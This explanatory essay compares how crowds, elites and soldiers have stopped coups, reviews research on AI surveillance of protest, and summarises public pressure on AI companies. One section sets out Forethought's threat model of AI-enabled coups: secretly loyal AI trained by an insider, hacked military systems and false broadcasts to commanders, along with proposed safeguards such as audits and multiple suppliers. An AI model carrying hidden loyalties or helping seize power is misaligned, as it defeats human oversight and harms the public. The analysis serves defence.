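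The American scholar Nathan Toronto coined the word "coupvolution" in 2011 for events that are both coup and revolution, and Beissinger classifies about 12 per cent of revolutions since 1900 this way. The word is accurate, but the officers' later actions are better evidence of whether they were serving the crowd or using it. The generals who replaced Mubarak governed until an elected president took office in June 2012, and even then they tried to keep some of his powers. In August 2013, after Morsi's removal, the security forces killed hundreds of his supporters. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had deposed him, became president the following year.

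A broader count than Croissant and colleagues' lists 77 mass uprisings against non-democratic rulers between 1945 and 2014, 22 of which involved a coup. Senior officers, like Egypt's generals, led 18 of those 22 coups, whereas junior officers have led most coup attempts overall. Senior officers have more to lose from a change of regime, so they may remove the ruler to preserve the rest of it. Countries also seemed more likely to become markedly less democratic after these coups than after others (41 per cent compared with 34 per cent), but with so few coups the gap amounts to only one or two cases.

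In 2013 the crowds came out before the army acted, which could be a reason to call the events a revolution, but this order tells us little about who was in control if the generals helped to bring out the crowds. Recordings leaked in 2015 appeared to show that senior officers had access to money from the United Arab Emirates meant for Tamarod, the petition movement behind the protests. Many of the protesters had their own reasons for wanting Morsi gone, whoever was paying for the organisation.

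### South Korea's new commemoration

South Koreans are still arguing over how to remember Yoon's failed takeover. On 24 November 2026 the government made 3 December an annual day of popular sovereignty, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. On the first one, President Lee Jae-myung thanked the citizens who had gone into the streets for their part in ending martial law (The Korea Times, *Lee pledges to open better future, build greater country*, 2026). The National Assembly gives lawmakers more of the credit. Its exhibition honours both citizens and lawmakers, and displays the gavel that the Speaker used when the resolution passed (Paik, *Assembly speaker marks Dec. 3 as symbol of people's triumph*).

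The leaders of Yoon's former party skipped the ceremony and visited another province. The Korea Times' *Rival parties trade barbs on 2nd anniv. of martial law declaration* reports that the party's chairman, Jang Dong-hyeok, accused Lee's party of exploiting the anniversary to portray conservatives as insurrectionists. Some of Jang's own lawmakers disagreed with him, and one senior member apologised and urged the party to accept the Supreme Court's ruling that the decree was unconstitutional. Near the Assembly, about 150 people rallied with signs that read "Martial law was just". A fringe politician planned to re-enact Yoon's declaration that night, at the minute Yoon had made it. A rally that small is weak evidence of what conservatives in general believe, but the absence of their party's leaders is stronger evidence.

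Lee became president because the takeover failed, so he benefits from the story that the whole people defeated it. That story has a good deal of truth in it, but it leaves out the helicopters' late arrival, the officers who stalled and the 18 lawmakers from Yoon's own party who voted to end the decree. A commemoration that honoured those 18 might be harder for conservatives to boycott.

The commemoration could affect whether people resist next time. Weingast thought a ruler would be restrained if citizens agreed in advance on what counts as a violation, and 3 December could serve as that kind of agreement if both parties observe it. If only one does, a future president could conclude that half the country might forgive him. Crediting only the crowd could also lead people to forget that lawmakers had to get into parliament and vote.

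### Why good witnesses mislead

People who know how a confrontation ended tend to think it was always likely to end that way, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Kuran showed why few people foresaw the revolutions of 1989, but almost everyone could explain them afterwards. One precaution is to imagine how a historian would have explained the outcome if the troops in Leipzig had opened fire. The historian would have cited the same debts, demoralised officials and weekly marches as reasons why a desperate regime was bound to shoot.

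Famous successes attract most of the research, and researchers' sources influence whom they credit. Garton Ash notes that the archives opened since 1989 have revealed a lot about high politics but very little about why ordinary people joined the crowds. A historian who works in party archives will read about leaders making decisions, while one who interviews former activists will hear about activism, so even careful research can produce a lopsided account. Participants also remember selectively, and after a victory more people recall having been in the square than were there.

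Favourite explanations also differ by country. The Dublin Review of Books retells a joke by the Polish dissident Adam Michnik that people in Washington credit Ronald Reagan with the fall of communism, those in the Vatican credit the Polish pope, and those in Warsaw credit Solidarity. Michnik was a prominent figure in Solidarity, but he thought the main cause was Gorbachev's change of policy. His opinion deserves extra weight because it gives his own side less of the credit. For the same reason, a general is more believable when he says the crowd stopped him than when he credits his conscience.

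Political scientists who build datasets usually have to put each event into a single category. Egypt in 2011 can appear as a success in a list of nonviolent campaigns and as a successful coup in a list of coups. Both entries are defensible, but anyone who compares the lists to see whether crowds or soldiers bring down more rulers will count Mubarak's fall twice. A dataset that allows only one main cause also cannot record that a crowd frightened the generals, who then removed the president.

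### Testing an explanation on the Soviet coup of 1991

Readers can test an explanation by checking whether officers defected before or after the crowds appeared, what commanders said at the time, and what happened in similar attempts that met no crowd. The Soviet coup of August 1991 is a good test case because people have attributed its failure to the crowd around the Russian parliament, to the officers who refused to attack it, and to the plotters' incompetence.

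The plotters made perhaps their worst mistake before any crowd had gathered. Early on 19 August, the KGB's Alpha unit surrounded the country house where Boris Yeltsin was staying but let him drive into Moscow, for reasons that are still unclear. Protest cannot explain this mistake, so the mistake supports the view that the plotters were irresolute or disorganised from the start. Maier likewise thinks the hardliners had already waited too long to reverse Gorbachev's concessions.

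The important defections came after people had begun gathering at the parliament. A few tank crews went over to Yeltsin on the first evening, and Alpha refused to storm the building on the second night, when tens of thousands surrounded it. We would expect this order if the crowd influenced the soldiers. But Yeltsin's open defiance also came before the defections, so timing alone cannot separate his influence from the crowd's.

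Commanders' statements should help explain the outcome, but most date from after the coup had failed. General Alexander Lebed, who inspected the parliament's defences, said he had warned his superiors that an assault would cause terrible bloodshed. If he did, the crowd mattered a great deal, because an assault would have killed far fewer people without it. A recording or written report from 20 August would be much better evidence than his recollection.

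The nearest Soviet precedent without a crowd is the removal of Nikita Khrushchev in October 1964. His colleagues acted while he was on holiday by the Black Sea, then announced that he was retiring because of his age and health. Nobody protested, and the plan worked. The plotters of 1991 also acted while the leader was on holiday in the south and blamed his health. But Khrushchev, unlike Gorbachev, gave in. In 1964 there was also no elected rival free in Moscow to call the change illegal, and the party's Central Committee had the formal right to replace Khrushchev. The comparison fits the view that the crowd mattered in 1991, but too much else differed for it to be strong evidence.

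In January 1991, seven months before the Moscow coup, the Alpha unit helped storm a television tower that unarmed civilians were guarding in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania. Soviet forces killed more than a dozen people. Unarmed civilians were therefore not enough to stop this unit. Gorbachev had denied ordering the Vilnius attack, so during the coup the officers had reason to fear that politicians would blame them again. In Moscow they also faced a larger crowd, in their own capital, defending a president whom Russians had just elected.

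The most plausible explanation combines these causes. The plotters' hesitation left Yeltsin free and gave people time to gather. The crowd then made an assault riskier for officers who already doubted that the plotters would win or would protect them afterwards. A document showing that the plotters had abandoned the assault before the crowd grew large would be strong evidence against this explanation.

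## What AI changes when rulers use it

Historians disagree about whether crowds, elites or soldiers stopped a given takeover, but all their explanations depend on the ruler needing many people to carry out his orders. AI could help a ruler find, frighten or replace the people who might refuse. Governments already use AI for surveillance, and researchers have begun to measure the effects.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

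The best evidence comes from China, where the finance ministry records local police contracts for facial-recognition software. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 that public security agencies had awarded to facial-recognition firms. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The researchers measured unrest using a database of events extracted from news reports, which recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

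Police bought more facial recognition software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the administrative level below a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. This makes it hard to tell whether the software works, because the places that buy the most also tend to have the most unrest, and a simple comparison could suggest that the software caused protests.

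Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which can affect whether a protest takes place but is outside the control of the police. From 18 weather measurements, and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, a statistical procedure chose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The researchers then tested whether favourable weather produced less unrest in prefectures whose police already had more facial recognition. Leaving out the other terms, their main estimate is:

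unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × W × A

Here W is how favourable the weather is to unrest and A is how much facial recognition software the police have already bought, both in standard deviations from the average. With an average amount of software (A = 0), the effect of the weather is 0.92. With one standard deviation more, it is a quarter smaller, at 0.69. When the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference.

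Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the police did not have a clear effect either. This counts against the idea that well-run cities simply buy more technology and have less unrest. But the main estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The police also chose when to buy the software, and they may have introduced other methods of control at the same time. The study left out national events, so it cannot show how facial recognition would affect a movement that spans the country. Beraja and colleagues caution that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI.

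*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, reaches a similar conclusion from different data. It located cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their positions with the locations of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone did not reliably reduce protests across a city, but in the most closely watched places they reduced protests within about 200 metres. Some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. The link with facial recognition is only a correlation, but both studies suggest that the police gain most from knowing who people are.

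Government spending on repression also funds better technology. Two years after winning a police contract that followed a period of unrest, firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, and had become three times as likely to start exporting. However, foreign buyers may not get the same results. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that China's surveillance is formidable because it combines technology with the Communist Party's organisation, which other governments cannot import.

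### Who stops protesting

Surveillance can also influence people the police never contact. For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan and reminded a random subset that the government could access information about their online activity. The reminder increased self-censorship on sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points on average. The increase was 6.1 points among people who regularly followed foreign media and 0.9 points among others. A promise of encryption had no detectable effect.

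A three-point effect is small, but it came from a short text in a survey. It was also largest among well-informed people, who may be the first to recognise a gradual power grab. However, the experiment measured only whether people skipped a survey question, which is very different from staying away from a protest.

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a formal model that separates how much people want to dissent from how bold they are and how much punishment they expect. Surveillance mainly changes how much punishment they expect, so a government that relies on it may silence people without reducing their grievances. Kuran expected revolutions to come as a surprise in this situation.

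Some people have more to lose than others when the police can identify them. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026) compared recent protests in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia and concluded that surveillance had changed who took part without ending protest. In Turkey, students and young activists remained visible, while journalists, academics and public-sector professionals increasingly withdrew or censored themselves. The report is qualitative and does not measure how many people withdrew or why. If the pattern is general, a movement could keep filling the streets while losing the participants who give it leverage, because a ruler can govern without students more easily than without civil servants.

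Surveillance may also keep officials from changing sides. USIP's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) warned that new technologies give protest fewer opportunities to prompt defections among a regime's loyalists. An official who sympathises with a movement may not dare to contact it if his phone could expose him.

Police in democracies now use similar tools at protests. Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations* includes an account from a woman who volunteers to observe immigration agents. She said that in Minneapolis in January 2026, an agent who had never met her greeted her by name and told her that he had facial recognition. He may have said this to deter her as well as to explain how he knew her name.

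### False alarms and missed threats

A ruler might prefer to find opponents before they act. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that such prediction forces him to choose between two errors. Software that gives each person a risk score needs a cut-off above which the police take action. If the cut-off is low, the police will pursue many harmless people and create new grievances, but if it is high, they will miss real opponents.

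Because active dissidents are rare, even accurate software can flag mostly other people. Suppose that 100 of a city's million inhabitants are organising a protest, and that the software correctly classifies 99 per cent of the organisers and 99 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 99 organisers and 9,999 other people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged will be an organiser. The police then have to choose between checking every case by hand, which loses the speed that made the software attractive, and acting on every alert, which antagonises thousands of families.

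Opponents also change their behaviour once they know what the software detects, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Local officials distort the data too. In 2022, officials in China's Henan province reportedly turned people's Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about frozen bank deposits. Better software would not prevent deliberate false alarms of this kind.

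Anastasopoulos and Lian think such systems produce cycles of tightening and sudden loosening. Their main example is China's strict Covid policy. In November 2022, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government announced its widest easing of the rules. But the policy was also straining the economy and the administration, so we cannot tell how much the health-code system's errors contributed to the change.

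Their arithmetic is correct, but it applies to picking out suspects from the whole population. Matching faces to a list is much easier. London's Metropolitan Police compare passers-by with a list of about 17,000 people. By the force's own count, the system gave ten false alerts in a year in which it scanned more than 3 million faces, Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports. A system that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of people would have given about 30,000. Accuracy also depends on how similar two faces must be before a force counts them as a match. Police in Delhi have accepted any similarity above 80 per cent, The New Indian Express' *When the state never forgets* reports.

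A ruler can punish protesters without predicting who will protest. Cameras record who was in the square, so most of the people he identifies will be people he wanted to find. The harm from false alarms also depends on what the police do next. A city might protest over ten thousand arrests but not over ten thousand warning phone calls. Better software could also make both errors rarer. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 100,000, the city in the example would have about ten false alarms. Some trade-off would remain, as Anastasopoulos and Lian say, but a ruler might readily accept it.

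Their account of Iran is better evidence that surveillance has limits. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras had not prevented the uprising, and the government still relied on men willing to shoot protesters to suppress it.

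### Replacing the people who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the same observation as La Boétie, that even dictators rely on others. If AI could do the jobs of soldiers, civil servants and other workers, and its makers could train it to obey one person, that person could replace anyone who refused orders. Strikes and civil disobedience might then stop working. After the takeover, the new ruler could replace his own allies as well.

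The argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published it in April 2025. These systems would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and could control robots that did physical work. Forethought considered it plausible that they would arrive within five or ten years, but acknowledged broad disagreement about this.

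Forethought describes several ways a small group could gain control of such systems. A head of state might insist that military AI obey him, as commander-in-chief. An executive at an AI company might secretly train a system to serve him and have it pass that loyalty on to the systems it helps build. A few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to hack into the army's machines, or to build weapons before anyone noticed.

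*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any plot. It argues that governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less and less reason to do what people want, even if each replacement is legal and profitable. Forethought makes a related comparison with countries that rely on oil or mineral revenue, whose governments are often less accountable because they do not depend on taxing their citizens.

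A coup gives people someone to resist and a day to start. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe involves no plot, so people may have no usurper to oppose, and by the time they agree that something has gone wrong, a strike may hurt only the strikers.

Even partial automation could help plotters. Suppose that a takeover succeeds if 40 of an army's 100 units take part and the others stay in their barracks. If 30 of the units are machines that obey the plotters, the plotters need only 10 of the 70 human units, so the share they have to win over falls from 40 per cent to 14 per cent. If a quarter of the human units would join, the plot would fail without automation, because only 25 units would take part. With automation it would succeed, because 17 or 18 human units would join the 30 machine units.

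Automation could also influence the units still deciding. In the earlier example of a soldier's choice, a unit obeyed the plotters once it put their chance of success above 60 per cent. If commanders know that 30 units are certain to move, many will raise their estimates. Forethought adds that plotters might hack the army's communications, or the AI adviser its officers use, and tell every commander at once that the coup has already succeeded. On Singh's account of coups, such a message, if convincing, could matter more than the machines' weapons.

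The example assumes that nobody fights back. If loyal units attacked the plotters, 40 units might not be enough. But Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Machines could therefore make a coup possible long before they made up most of an army.

### How close machines are to doing this work

Security forces are still overwhelmingly human in 2026. Drones are central to the war in Ukraine, but people launch, supply and repair them, and usually choose their targets. When facial recognition software identifies someone the police want to stop, an officer has to stop them. A general who wanted to seize power today would still have to persuade soldiers.

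Office work is easier to automate than soldiering. A laptop could now do the work of the secretaries Kapp lacked, but it could not make the banks give him money or restore power in Berlin. Clerks may therefore lose their leverage well before electricians do. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could cut this to below $1. Even at that price, robots could not break a strike at a power station until they could do the strikers' jobs.

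It is also uncertain whether AI would obey an unlawful order. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that when researchers directly asked a chatbot how a non-democratic government could weaken a protest movement, it explained how. Describing repression is very different from carrying it out, so this is weak evidence of what a military system would do.

Forethought expects strong pressure on developers to make military AI follow the law, but the law may be unclear when it matters. President Yoon used a constitutional power to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to remove him for it. A machine outside the National Assembly would have had to decide within minutes whether to block the lawmakers. One that obeyed the president unless an order was clearly illegal might have kept them out.

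Some soldiers in Seoul moved slowly because they had doubts. Machines would do this only if their designers planned for it, perhaps by making them wait for a second authority to confirm any order against a parliament. But people do not reliably refuse unlawful orders either. Armies repressed the protests in 19 of the 40 endgames that Croissant and colleagues studied, and a machine that always followed the law would have done better than those armies.

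Holding a country is harder than seizing its capital. Myanmar's generals have not managed to hold theirs even with a large army. Machines could guard ministries and roads, but they would need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and a hostile population could sabotage all of these. The technicians who kept the machines running would have great leverage, but they would be few enough for a ruler to pay well or watch closely. If his income came from mines or data centres that he could defend, he might not need to control the rest of the country. No ruler has tried relying on machines in this way, so nobody knows whether it would work.

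### Takeover before full automation

If AI can help a leader weaken the checks on his power one at a time, he may not need robot soldiers. Governments lack the staff to enforce many of their laws fully. Forethought suggests that cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce these laws selectively against his opponents. He could also replace the employees of bodies that are supposed to check him, such as an electoral commission, with software that does what he wants.

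Each step in expanding facial recognition could have an innocent explanation. Delhi's police acquired it in 2018 after a court order meant to help trace missing children. Within a year, they were using it on crowds at political gatherings, according to The New Indian Express. In 2026 they used a live version at youth protests, and a challenge has reached the Delhi High Court. Hong Kong's government cited crime prevention and national security when it added facial recognition to its street cameras on 16 November 2026. It has about 5,000 cameras and plans to have 60,000 by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*. The students in the 2016 and 2017 march experiments in Hong Kong did not face a system like this.

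Many people approve of such tools. Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* reports that about 41 per cent of Americans supported a hypothetical surveillance system even when told it could identify people at unauthorised protests. Support was 33 per cent among people under 30 and 51 per cent among those over 60. In Weingast's terms, most older people were like the townspeople who saw no reason to help the farmers. Karpa also warns of a ratchet effect, in which a government builds a surveillance system for one purpose and its successors inherit it, so a later leader who wanted to repress protest would not have to announce anything new.

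An open attempt to use facial recognition against a particular group can still unite people. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament effectively banned Pride marches. CIVICUS's *Facial recognition* cites the ban as an example of how the technology can restrict protest. That June, a very large crowd marched in Budapest anyway. Unlike a police software contract, the ban was a clear violation with a fixed date.

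This gradual route requires fewer technical advances than any other way AI could help a ruler. It also leaves the public the most time to respond, because elections, courts and strikes still work while the leader is expanding his power. But people would have to object to purchases and staffing decisions years before these did any visible harm.

### AI as an aid to movements

Citizens can use technology too. Brookings' *How technology is altering citizen protests* (2025) notes that digital tools help people organise protests, record what the police do and hold officials to account. AI could make some of this much faster. A small group of lawyers could use it to compare hundreds of new decrees with the old law and show how the changes fit together, which might make a gradual power grab easier to recognise. Volunteers could use it to sort thousands of videos of police violence by time and place,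 or to translate strike instructions into every language spoken in a factory.

These uses would help people notice a takeover and agree that it was happening, which the theory of coordination suggests they often fail to do. AI could also make agreement harder. If plotters can fake a video call like the one Erdoğan made in 2016, viewers may not trust a real one. A movement would need to arrange beforehand how genuine appeals will reach people, for example through several broadcasters and well-known local leaders at once.

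Governments also have far more money, data and computing power than activists. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that activists who use an American company's AI may have to send sensitive data to remote servers, and could lose access if the company changes its terms. Open models, which people can run on their own computers, avoid both problems. But many come from firms in authoritarian countries, and outsiders can't easily check how those firms trained them. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore recommend more funding for encryption and other secure tools. They also recommend publicising the mistakes of surveillance systems, because people may fear a system less once they have seen it fail.

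AI will probably help citizens most with information. It helps them much less once a ruler no longer needs their labour, because even a well-organised strike is weak if he can replace the strikers.

### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

Forethought proposes that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. It also proposes that military systems take orders through several officials, so that no single person can direct enough of them to seize power. Under its proposals, companies would record how their staff use AI internally and secure their AI systems well enough that even senior executives couldn't tamper with them.

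Governments should also buy military AI from several independent suppliers. In the army with 30 machine units, suppose three suppliers each provide ten. If one supplier's machines are secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 20 refuse to take part, the plotters need 30 of the 70 human units, instead of the 10 they would need if all the machines were loyal to them. If all the machines refuse, the plotters need 40 of the 70, or 57 per cent. That is a larger share than they would need in an army with no machines, so automation with good safeguards could make a coup harder than it is today.

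Using several suppliers does not help if every system has to obey the same commander-in-chief. It also gives little protection if the suppliers all build their products on the same AI, because one hidden loyalty in that AI could affect all of them. Forethought therefore wants the suppliers to use AI from separate projects.

To find hidden loyalties, independent auditors would examine a system's internals, its training data and the code its developers used. Forethought concedes that this may fail if the auditors have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting. A company can also change the system after it passes inspection, so auditors would have to check the version the army uses and repeat the check after every update.

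A leader powerful enough to attempt a takeover could remove the safeguards first. Forethought accepts this risk, but argues that some safeguards, such as a supplier's terms of service, would be hard for one person to remove. Others might deter leaders who would seize power only if it were easy. Removing a safeguard could also serve as a warning. If the law prohibited any single person from commanding the army's machines, a president's attempt to change it would be a recognisable violation, made while most soldiers and officials were still human and could refuse to cooperate.

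## Public pressure on AI companies and governments: the record so far

Safeguards against AI-enabled coups only help if companies and governments adopt them in time, which they may not do without pressure. The public has shown that it can apply pressure. In November 2026, voters in dozens of American communities turned against the data centres that AI runs on. Cases in which the public changed how a company trains or releases AI are much harder to find. When companies have changed course, employees, courts, officials or accidents have usually had a more direct influence.

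### What people tell pollsters

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 American adults from late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, about a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8 per cent said it was too slow. Three quarters of Democrats and just over half of Republicans chose "too fast". In another poll that month, which Gold (2026) described in *The public wants a say in AI development*, only half of voters said AI was developing too fast.

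About eight in ten adults in the first poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About half said the same about promoting innovation. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so the poll does not show what they would give up for human control.

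The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025 and reported the results in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025). Sixty-four per cent opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported what the institute called the status quo of fast, unregulated development. The 5 per cent figure probably understates support for current policy, because few people are likely to favour anything described as unregulated.

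Polls on a 2024 California bill show how much a poll's wording and sponsor can affect its results. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found between 59 and 70 per cent support in three polls of Californians, while the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 per cent.

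Many people who want AI to slow down doubt that it will. In the fuller analysis of the Future of Life Institute's survey (2025), a majority expected someone to develop superhuman AI anyway. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Los Angeles Times that he expected AI to keep evolving and that he had no way to control it. In the threshold models, people who think resistance is hopeless stay at home even if protesting is perfectly safe. People who want a slowdown also lack an obvious party to vote for, since 39 per cent of adults in Labow's poll trusted neither party to handle AI well.

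### How much AI moves votes

Polls from the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 seem to conflict on whether AI influenced voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. But the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (quoted in Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

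The results are compatible if NBC's respondents could name several major factors and Cygnal's had to choose one. Someone who voted mainly on the cost of living might blame data centres for her electricity bill, and would then count towards NBC's 56 per cent but not Cygnal's 1 per cent. A CNN poll falls in between. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* reports that 88 per cent of people who voted Democratic for the House would oppose a data centre in their community, but fewer than three in ten called the issue crucial to their vote.

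It is unclear whether any politician lost a seat because of AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication as "AI boosters". If 80 per cent of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if AI had no effect on the vote. Democrats who criticised data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), but it was a bad year for Republicans generally.

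Politicians' behaviour before the election is better evidence. A Democratic adviser quoted by Mills noticed that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a response to public resistance, though he had not seen their private polling. Only the Pennsylvanian was re-elected, but both men seem to have thought that voters cared about the issue.

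The industry also spent heavily on the election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI-funded super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns, spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. These super PACs belong to two opposing networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

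Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result hardly favoured light regulation. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican senator whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. However, most Republicans backed by either network lost, so although these results suggest that money could not easily buy voters' approval, they do not show that voters preferred the side that wanted safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

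### The votes against data centres

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres that day, and the side opposing development won 40. In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* had listed at least five for the whole year. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that citizens proposed more than half of the November measures and that 77 per cent of voters rejected development. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimated that the technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

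The measures varied in scope, duration and legal force. In Ohio, four communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while Urbana, Piqua and three others banned all data centres (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*, 2026). Elsewhere the limits last only 180 days, and some of the votes were only advisory.

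Supporters of the industry point out that these places are not typical of the country. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the measures were in Ohio. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities nationally, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre built in their community.

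Local ballots on data centres avoid several problems that make mass resistance difficult. People can see the building site or its plans, they vote on a fixed date, and a secret ballot protects them from retaliation. They also don't need to know how many others will join them, because voting takes a few minutes and each vote counts whatever the turnout.

Votes against data centres will probably have little immediate effect on AI companies. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, and that those with permits will largely go ahead. State law often protects projects that officials have already approved. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) adds that new limits may make existing data centres more valuable, because they will face less competition. The companies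 that already have the most computing power could therefore benefit from these votes.

A company that one town rejects can also try the next. A town that has avoided a data centre has little reason to help its neighbour, as in Weingast's example of the ruler who robs the farmers and then the townspeople. To try to overcome this problem, a coalition called Conserve Ohio helped more than a dozen communities draft their measures, and is collecting signatures for an amendment to the state constitution that would ban large data centres.

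The voters' motives limit what we can learn from their victory about public control of AI. WVXU found that Ohioans worried mainly about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, thinks wider fears about AI also affected people's views of the buildings. But if companies paid for their own power supply and used less water, many opponents might be satisfied, even if the AI inside the buildings became more dangerous.

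### Petitions, protests and customers

Campaigns about the technology itself have attracted many signatures but few demonstrators. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Prince Harry, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

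No government has imposed the ban. In March 2023, the institute had also asked AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed the request, but no major developer agreed to pause. Signing takes a minute and carries little risk, so a signature reveals little about what the signer would do if a company ignored the request. The 2025 statement may have been more useful for showing conservatives and progressives that they agreed with each other, which neither side could have learned from its own members.

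Demonstrations have been very small. Several dozen people protested outside Google DeepMind's London offices in June 2025, accusing the company of breaking a promise about safety testing. That September, activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of DeepMind and Anthropic, and both companies carried on developing AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) included a photograph of supporters of restrictions outside a New York City Council hearing on AI safety in October 2026, captioned as a small group. These numbers are far below the 3.5 per cent of a population that campaigners sometimes aim for.

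Turnout may be low because advanced AI has not yet given most people a reason to protest on any particular day. Someone who worries about losing her job in five years can keep putting off protesting from one month to the next. Fear is an unlikely explanation, since protests of this kind are legal in London and New York.

Customers have occasionally made a company reverse a decision quickly. When OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who were attached to it complained so loudly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. It retired the model anyway in February 2026. The customers wanted a product they already knew, and the company could provide it at little cost. Boycotters trying to slow AI development would be asking much more of the company, and they might take their money to a rival developing AI just as fast.

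### Why employees have more leverage

An AI company can lose thousands of customers without much trouble, but it may depend on a few hundred researchers who would take years to replace. They know which projects matter and can often find another job in the same city. They also see problems before outsiders do, since they may have worked on the tests of a dangerous model that voters usually learn about from the company or the press.

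OpenAI's staff demonstrated this leverage in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was chief executive again within five days. Their threat was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire them. But they also had shares to sell, which would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed. The episode shows that employees can overrule a board, even one that was supposed to put safety ahead of profit, but it is not evidence that they would take the same risk to slow the company down.

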